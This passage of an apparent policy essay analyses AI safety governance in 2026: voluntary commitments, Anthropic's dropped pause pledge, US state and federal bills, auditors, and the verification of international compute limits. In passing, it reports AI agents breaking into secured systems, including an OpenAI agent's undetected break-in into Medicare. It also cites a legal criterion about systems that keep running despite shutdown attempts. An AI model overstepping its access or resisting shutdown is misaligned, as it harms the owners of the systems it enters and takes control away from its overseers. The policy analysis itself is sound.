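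The calculation assumes that the rule covers both companies. If only one faces the fine, that company stays careful while its rival goes fast, and the careful company gets 1, the worst result in the table. This is the serious version of the argument that regulating American companies would give Chinese ones the lead. The calculation also assumes that an inspector can tell whether a company is being careful, which is easy if the rule is "publish a report by this date" and hard if it is "test adequately".

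A promise can sometimes hold without a fine, because real companies face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each company stays careful until the other cheats, and then goes fast in every later round. Let d be the chance that there is another round after each one. Staying careful is worth 3/(1 − d) in total, and cheating is worth 4 + 2d/(1 − d), so staying careful is worth more when d is above one half. A private promise can therefore survive if the companies think another round is more likely than not and each can see what the other is doing. Neither condition is safe to assume in AI, because a developer that expects the first company with very advanced AI to win outright won't count on many later rounds, and rivals cannot watch each other's training.

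The two companies might instead sign a contract that imposes damages for going fast, but competition law limits what rivals may agree to. The US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a safety motive is a weak defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous, but the Supreme Court rejected that justification in 1978. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits against AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development.

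Under antitrust law, rivals may still share information about dangers or write technical standards together, but an agreement to delay products is much riskier. A statute avoids this problem because companies that obey the same law have not conspired with each other. Congress can also protect an agreement from antitrust claims, as the Defense Production Act does for certain voluntary agreements that the government approves. Firms may therefore need the government's permission even for a voluntary agreement.

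### The promises of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. They counted only what each company had published itself by the end of 2024. Two scorers, working independently, agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest.

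The average company met 53.3% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80.0%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Apple scored 13.3%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safety of advanced AI, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the 16 scored zero and the average was about 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9% in one place, but that is impossible with eleven zeros and a top score of 66.7%.) All 16 companies had described what their models could do, which also helps to promote the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

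A company may have scored low because it did not publish what it had done, not because it broke a promise. Companies had promised public reports for only some of their commitments, and a developer has a sound reason not to publish the details of its security. Some high scores also mean little. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, several of them because they made no models of that kind. Wang and colleagues also could not tell what the companies would have done without the commitments, so even OpenAI's score of 83.3% does not show that the commitments changed its behaviour.

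The White House could not tell whether companies were keeping their commitments either, because it had set up no way to monitor them. In the terms of the game, the chance of detecting a violation (p) was close to zero and there was no penalty (F). The companies with the best scores may have been the ones that already wanted to do what they promised, and Wang and colleagues suspect this was true of the first seven signatories.

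### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic made a stricter promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. It committed to pause developing more dangerous models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that the science of measuring dangerous abilities was less clear-cut than it had hoped, that no company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, and that governments had been slow to act. The new policy relies more on published plans and risk reports.

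The argument about pausing alone closely matches the game. A careful company with a fast rival gets a payoff of 1, and Anthropic in effect declined to accept that result. Even if its reasoning is sound, it implies that voluntary promises are unreliable, because a pledge to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, which is also when the company has most reason to rewrite the pledge. Nobody outside Anthropic could stop it from changing its own pledge.

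Companies sometimes limit their own work without a legal duty, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they paused some work after the break-ins of 2026. Those pauses followed public embarrassment and were mostly short. They are evidence that developers respond to a shock, but companies have to keep a pledge even when there has been no shock and a rival is about to overtake them.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

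On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The text is one page long and describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that stop models from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
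2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports of the internal team and the auditor.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The Accord's coverage is also incomplete, since Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

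The Accord became more specific on 3 December, when members of Trump's Super Intelligence Force met the six companies and, CNA (2026) reports, they set deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. Each company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check.

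Dated milestones improve on the 2023 commitments because outsiders can at least see whether a company has hired an auditor. Outsiders will learn less about what the auditor finds, since under the Accord the reports go to the company's own board. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments state what evidence would count as success and let the public verify it.

The Force gives companies some reason to keep their promises beyond what the text provides. Besides Jay Clayton, its leaders include Andrew Ferguson, whose Federal Trade Commission is investigating the industry, and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic. A company that ignores a milestone will disappoint officials who can subpoena it or advise against buying from it. That may well lead companies to comply, but it depends on who holds those jobs and what they care about. The Force must also report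 on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, or by about 1 February 2027.

### The laws that already exist

The European Union and several US states have binding rules for frontier developers. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, and puts extra duties on developers of the most capable ones. The main duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

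| Law | Main duties | Largest penalty | Start | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Document the model and summarise its training data; for the most capable models, also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in October; no fine announced |
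| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | No penalty announced |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 | Not yet in force |

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. It goes further than the California and New York laws because, as Crowell & Moring notes, it requires safety audits as well as transparency plans and incident reports. An auditor can find a failing that the company has not noticed or would rather not report.

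California's SB 53 legally requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating this requirement when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model, which OpenAI denied. The dispute would have ended there under a purely voluntary scheme, but SB 53 allows the state's attorney general to take it to court. California's November suit against OpenAI, however, relied on other laws.

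California's SB 53 requires developers to keep the promises in their current frameworks, but lets them weaken those promises if they soon publish the new version and their reasons. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, and did not prevent it from doing so.

The state penalties also look small compared with what deterrence would require. If skipping a safety step is worth $100 million to a developer and regulators catch a quarter of such breaches, the fine would have to exceed $400 million to deter it. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. The European maximum for a company with annual sales of $20 billion would be $600 million, which is enough. A public finding of lawbreaking can hurt a company more than the fine does, especially if the company sells to banks and hospitals, so the state laws have some value as deterrents, but their main value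 is probably the information they force developers to disclose.

These laws are evidence against a strong version of the follower view, because companies cannot opt out of them. That evidence is limited, because frontier developers were already publishing safety frameworks before SB 53 required it. But compulsory incident reports and the audits in Illinois go beyond what most companies had been doing.

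### The fight over preemption

The US state laws may not last, because federal law can displace them, which is called preemption. Technology companies mostly want one national standard. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, pointed to laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). He thinks small firms suffer most from such conflicts. The association has estimated that preemption would improve the federal government's finances by about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That figure rests on the association's own assumptions (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*,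 2026).

Opponents of overriding state AI laws reply that Congress has passed no general safety rules to replace them. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel a state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

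Even without that power, federal officials have influenced what US states do. In February the White House wrote to a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department. But Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though the trade group had asked him to veto it.

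In Utah, one government mattered a great deal because it kept another from making rules. This is consistent with Garfinkel's argument, since he claimed only that governments would be important. It fits the follower view almost as well, because much of the industry wanted that outcome.

Congress is now considering whether a federal law should be a ceiling or a floor for state rules. If a federal law required one audit a year and a US state required two, a ceiling would cancel the second audit and a floor would let it stand. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that it turned the existing floor "into a federal ceiling".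 A group of 203 state legislators also objected. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, said in December that three years "is a lifetime in AI".

### The FRONTIER Act and the superintelligence ban

Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into several bills. Most of the package passed the House Science Committee in July (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The two put the safety rules in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July.

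The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains how that version would work. Every company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on it and notify a new official in the Commerce Department of critical safety incidents. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in recent AI spending would also have to write and follow a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, would have to hire a federally licensed private verifier and give it access to unredacted records at any time. A breach could cost up to $1 million a day.

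The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary stop a company from developing, releasing or using a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would have to give written reasons and state what would end the order. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the company could challenge the order at a hearing and in court. Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June had none of these features. The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, although they could presumably still restrict one on other grounds, such as export control.

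The July version would have stopped US states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and its sponsors aimed that clause at the California, New York and Illinois laws. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a new version that would override only weaker state laws. Courts would have to decide which laws are "more protective", which is hard to judge when one requires faster reports and another requires fuller ones. Lau and colleagues add that the new version would require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to help build new models with little human involvement. By 1 December, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan had not released the full text.

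In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a far more drastic bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system. Penalties could reach 20 years in prison, and several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News.

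The ban's scope would depend on how many of the bill's criteria for superintelligence a system must meet. According to Crowell & Moring, these criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to break into secured systems, and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. Existing models help with AI research, and OpenAI's agents have broken into secured systems. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban might cover products on sale today, but if a system had to meet all of them, a developer could avoid the ban by removing one ability.

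Neither bill had reached the House floor by early December, and any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, and overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. So a federal law needs either his signature or the votes of many Republicans. That is feasible for a law on audits and incident reports but very unlikely for a ban. At the debate on 1 December, Keith reports, Fiefia was not confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center did not expect one either.

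### Companies that ask for regulation

OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for mandatory rules. OpenAI called for binding national safety regulation in September 2026, and Anthropic had supported SB 53 a year earlier. Such requests make sense in the two-company game, because a company that prefers a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 2 has a reason to want a fine that applies to both companies.

Critics, including Chesterman and Ferguson, suspect that the leading firms want rules that newcomers would struggle to afford. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture by frightening people.

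The laws passed so far give this charge limited support. A start-up with $20 million in revenue falls below the main thresholds in California and New York, and below those for frameworks and audits in the FRONTIER Act. A company that crosses the federal thresholds is already spending a billion dollars on AI, so the cost of an audit is unlikely to keep it out of the market. The charge is more plausible against a prior-approval system like the one Sanders and Casar propose, since a newcomer might run out of money while waiting for permission. The leading companies' own schemes can also raise barriers if the shared standards suit the methods those companies already use.

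The rules a company will accept matter more than its motives. A company that mainly wants safety should tolerate a national minimum standard that lets US states demand more, and should accept verifiers it cannot choose. One that mainly wants protection should prefer a national limit on what states can demand, along with duties that are expensive for small firms and familiar to large ones. These preferences are imperfect evidence of motive, because an honest company might also want a single national rule to avoid following fifty state rules.

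OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It later supported national rules, and may have done so because it had changed its mind, because the proposal was milder, or because it wanted national rules to replace those of the US states. A vote on Trahan's new version would let all the large developers show which rules they prefer.

### Law that is captured, outdated or unenforced

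A binding rule can be hardly better than a voluntary promise if companies write it, new technology makes it outdated, or officials don't enforce it.

Industry can capture regulators wherever they depend on it for expertise, but that is a weak reason to rely on voluntary promises instead, because companies write those without outside participation. Legislators have to publish a bill, opponents can amend it, and a court can interpret its words against the company that suggested them. A better objection is that a captured law may do harm by giving false reassurance or blocking stronger laws, and a weak federal law that barred stricter state rules would do both.

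Winter and Bullock's remedy for outdated law was to let regulators update it without a new statute. The FRONTIER Act would partly do this by giving the new Commerce official 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Its threshold is less flexible, because the official could raise it above 10^26 operations but, according to the July summary, could not lower it. If engineers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law would not cover those models until Congress amended it. A better design would allow the threshold to move in either direction, with some limit on how far an agency could extend its own reach.

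The most serious complaint so far is lack of enforcement. No company has yet paid a fine under the laws in the table. But in early December the European power to fine was only four months old, and New York's law had not taken effect. Attorneys general also need evidence, which compulsory reports help to supply. Legislators can reduce the risk that a law goes unenforced by giving several officials the power to act. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let state attorneys general who opt in enforce many of its duties, so a federal administration friendly to a company could not by itself shield it from enforcement.

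### Liability, insurance and private auditors

Some people who distrust regulators would rather let injured people sue, let insurers charge careless developers more, and let private experts inspect the models. Bills in Congress take the first approach. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed letting victims of hacking by AI agents sue, and Trahan has a similar bill.

Liability has an advantage over detailed regulation, because the developer decides how to prevent harm and pays if it fails. It works poorly when the possible damage is more than the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $1 billion. So it would not spend $2 billion to remove the risk, even though doing so would prevent $10 billion in expected harm. Liability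 would not work at all if the harm were irreversible and so large that no courts survived to enforce it.

Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, since an insurer with more money than the developer would insist on precautions. But insurers have limits too. In the 1950s, American insurers would cover only a small part of the damage a bad nuclear accident might do. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which capped operators' liability and added a government guarantee, and the private market for nuclear insurance developed with this support.

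In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman argue that insurers cannot price AI risks until the law establishes who is liable for them. They also argue that only a government can impose minimum standards on companies that did not volunteer, or license private inspectors and revoke their licences. They want these inspectors to compete to test AI models against goals that the public has set. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes this approach, so he has an interest in the conclusion.

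The history is less one-sided than the paper suggests. American railway companies, which it mentions, agreed on time zones among themselves in 1883, and Congress did not write the zones into law until 1918. The arrangement lasted because no railway gained by running on a different time from all the others. Careful testing of AI is different, because a developer can gain by being the one that skips it. Private coordination is likely to be enough for things like common file formats or a shared scale for rating weaknesses in models, but much less likely to be enough where a company can gain by breaking the agreement.

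Licensed verifiers would also need state oversight. Fiefia worries about companies choosing and paying their own auditors, because an auditor who finds fault may lose the client. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the June 2026 discussion draft would have let regulators revoke a verifier's licence for a serious lack of independence. But the draft would also have protected verifiers from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, which would have given them less reason to audit carefully.

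*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, that shows how much auditors' reports depend on how they are chosen, paid and checked. The regulator required factories to hire private auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the regulator instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

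The auditors were private firms in both groups, and the improvement came from a public body taking away the factory's power to choose its auditor. The FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte and Trahan introduced it, would let the developer choose its own verifier. It would license the verifiers and have Congress's audit office report each year on whether they were independent of the industry.

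## Agreements between states

Even a well-enforced US law would not bind a developer in Beijing or Abu Dhabi. Garfinkel's fourth premise also covers international agreements. Only states can make treaties, so the premise depends on whether a treaty can do something useful that a pact between companies cannot.

### What a treaty adds

Companies can make promises across borders. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its severe risks below thresholds they had set. The British and South Korean governments arranged the pledge but could not enforce it. DeepSeek, which released one of China's strongest models eight months later, had not signed.

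A treaty between states can bind private firms, as the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does. Each member state must make the treaty's prohibitions a crime in its own law, so they apply to chemical companies even though the companies are not parties to the treaty. International inspectors can visit commercial plants that handle certain chemicals. Members may not trade the most dangerous chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gives those countries a reason to join. A similar treaty on AI could require China to regulate DeepSeek and the United States to regulate Meta, open data centres in both countries to inspectors, and deny chips to states that refused to take part.

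In the two-company game, a fine works only if it covers both companies, which one country's law may not do. An agreement between states addresses this weakness, but it still depends on its members complying. Syria's forces, for example, used chemical weapons after the country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013.

To ratify a treaty, a US president also needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. The president can sign an executive agreement without that consent, but a successor can usually abandon it. A ratified treaty may not last either. President Trump withdrew in 2019 from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the Senate had approved in 1988.

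### Companies that ask governments to coordinate

People in the AI industry have asked governments for help of this kind. The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* appealed to governments about the speed of AI development, which companies cannot settle among themselves. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace of progress, and cooperating globally.

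Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, but it could not commit to the other two alone. An agreement among American rivals to slow down risks antitrust suits, and it would not bind Chinese companies. The companies closest to the problem therefore seem to accept Garfinkel's claim that some remedies need governments.

The leading companies also have an interest in whether developers slow down, because they would stay ahead if everyone slowed down equally. A Chinese official could reasonably see such a proposal as a way to preserve the American lead, even if Amodei made it in good faith.

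### What inspectors would count

States will hesitate to limit their own developers unless they can check that rivals are doing the same. Suppose two governments agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations without first passing a safety review. Verification might work as follows:

1. Chip makers report every advanced AI chip they sell, and owners register where it is.
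2. Each government looks for undeclared data centres in the other country, using satellite images, electricity use and customs records.
3. Inspectors visit declared data centres and compare the chips there with the register.
4. Inspectors check whether those chips have carried out a forbidden training run.
5. If something does not match, inspectors investigate and report to the member states, which decide what to do.

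Computing power is a convenient thing to count because the largest runs need so much of it. If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 might manage in practice, finishing a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 32,000 chips

Those chips, with cooling and other equipment, would draw roughly 45 megawatts. Only a few companies design such chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of them.

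*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, compares ten methods by how much cooperation they need. Governments can use satellites and financial intelligence without the other side's consent. Inspections require the other side to grant access, and some methods need special features built into the chips. A government could therefore start monitoring a rival before any treaty existed, but it would learn more about the size of a data centre than about what its computers were doing.

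Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 1% of them for a forbidden training run. The probability that a random sample of n chips includes none of those is about 0.99^n, so a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

That helps only if governments can tell what a chip has done. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally record a snapshot of the model weights in their memory. The developer would keep detailed records of each training run, and inspectors could repeat parts of the run from those records to check whether they produce the weights in the snapshots. The chip's owner must not be able to alter the snapshots, which is hard to ensure when a national intelligence service may be helping the owner.

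*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of safeguards, meant to avoid dependence on any one. They include security features in chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and protection for whistleblowers. If each layer had a 50% chance of missing a violation and the layers were fully independent, all six would miss it only 1.6% of the time. But a government that controls a site might interfere with several layers at once, and much of the equipment still needs to be developed and tested against such an opponent.

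### What a country could hide

A government could use chips that it had smuggled in, made in secret or bought before the register began. It could also divide a large training run among many sites. Ten sites with 3,200 chips each would each draw about 4.5 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a data centre. Training across distant sites is harder because the computers have to exchange large amounts of data, but the company Prime Intellect trained a fairly small model this way in 2024, using computers on three continents.

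Even at a declared site, forbidden work may resemble permitted work. Some training methods make a model generate huge numbers of answers and reward the good ones, which from outside can look like a company serving its customers. An inspector could tell the difference by examining the code and weights, but those are the secrets a developer least wants a foreign inspector to see. Researchers have proposed ways for an inspector to confirm particular facts about a run without seeing the rest, though nobody has shown that these work at the scale of a frontier data centre.

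The threshold can also become outdated, like the one in the FRONTIER Act. If training became ten times more efficient, a forbidden run would need 3,200 chips instead of 32,000. Once a model exists, someone can copy its weights onto a few storage drives, which satellites cannot detect.

Verification also has to be fast. Let D be the time inspectors need to detect cheating, R the time other states need to respond, and B the time a cheat needs to gain an advantage that others cannot reverse. The agreement protects its members only if

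D + R < B

For nuclear weapons, B includes the months or years needed to produce material and build a bomb. Nobody has a good estimate of B for AI, and it could be short if a country already has a powerful model and only needs to improve it.

### Two weapons treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires member states without nuclear weapons to declare their nuclear material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure it, seal containers and install cameras. They try to detect the disappearance of a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kilograms.

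This system has failed in different ways. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors did not discover until after the 1991 Gulf War, largely because they had been visiting only declared sites. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a stronger agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. In North Korea, inspectors did find discrepancies in the government's account of its plutonium in 1992, but the country still announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors can only report violations and depend on other states to stop them.

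The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and biodefence laboratories. American AI companies could make the same two objections to inspections of their work.

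The two treaties turned out differently partly for physical reasons, which apply to some parts of AI more than others.

| | Nuclear material | Biological agents | AI chips | Trained model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people copy it cheaply? | No | Yes, microbes multiply | No | Yes |
| Does making it need large, unusual sites? | Usually | No | Yes | For the largest models |
| Can it move or spread without a large site? | In small amounts | Yes | In small numbers | Yes |
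| Do international inspectors check it? | Yes, in most countries | No | No | No |

Before training, AI is more like a nuclear programme, because it depends on specialised equipment that is hard to hide. Once trained, a model is more like a biological agent, because it is easy to copy and conceal. Inspectors would therefore do best to concentrate on chips and large training runs, even though the finished model does the harm.

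The nuclear comparison also has a political flaw. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections only in states that have renounced nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers it recognises accept some inspections voluntarily. An AI treaty would need to open the leading powers' own facilities to inspection, so the INF Treaty of 1987 is a closer precedent. Under that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while they were still rivals, and each let the other's inspectors watch the gates of a missile plant. However, a missile is much easier to recognise than a forbidden training run.

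### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the research organisation Brookings, the American delegation consisted of technical experts, while the Chinese one included political and foreign policy officials. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), citing four attendees, reports that the Chinese side treated American fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally regarded American proposals to limit a capability as a trap.

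In November of that year, Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries at that point. The Geneva channel did not continue under the next US president.

Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos helped revive the idea. Xiao (2026) recounts in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start an official dialogue. At their Washington summit in September, they established it and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out the two governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence"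 where Beijing wrote "AI".

InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would count or what information each side would share.

An incident channel also depends on what governments know about incidents at home. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, argues that both countries would first need to make large AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. OpenAI took about two months to notice that its agent had broken into Medicare. During that time, the US government could not have used a hotline to report the break-in, because OpenAI itself did not know about it.

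### What followed in November

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the two countries had agreed to establish the incident channel, but not that it was operating. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

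The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This is broader than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

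The wording is also ambiguous. Bessent refers to "any military decisions" in one place and any "major military operation" in another in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An air-defence system that fires at incoming missiles within seconds might violate the first version but not the second. A person could also count as "involved" if they approved hundreds of machine-chosen targets without time to examine any of them.

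These talks are still useful because a government that mistakes a runaway agent for a deliberate attack might retaliate, and both countries gain by avoiding that, whichever leads in AI. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August. The hotline did not limit weapons, and the test-ban talks had begun years before, so it probably contributed little to the treaty. But it shows that rivals can agree on how to communicate even when they cannot yet agree on limits.

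### Rules for the whole world

Agreements among larger groups of countries are mostly no stronger. Chesterman describes the international response to AI as "overwhelmingly non-binding". He cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the seven members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, had joined all seven of the most important initiatives, and that more than a hundred states had joined none. He writes that governments discussing AI at a UN summit that year had neither the will nor the money to create an ambitious new institution.

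In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to report each year on AI's risks, opportunities and effects, along with a regular dialogue among governments. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The panel may summarise evidence but not prescribe policy. It could still help with a treaty, because governments that disagree about the danger will not agree on limits. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, often the model for such proposals, has given governments a shared account of the science since 1990, but emissions kept rising for decades.

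One exception to the non-binding pattern is the treaty on AI that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened for signature in September 2024. It binds the states that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But each state can choose how to deal with private companies and need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, so it would not settle a dispute over a frontier training run.

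### What one state can do alone

The United States has imposed export controls on chips, which need no agreement with China. American companies design most of the best AI chips, and US rules can also apply to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Unlike the directive on Fable 5, these controls limit what foreign developers can build. Successive administrations have tightened and loosened them many times.

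| Date | US action | Effect on Chinese access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Covers more chips and more countries | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Issues a rule for chip exports to most of the world | Tighter on paper |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China | Tighter |
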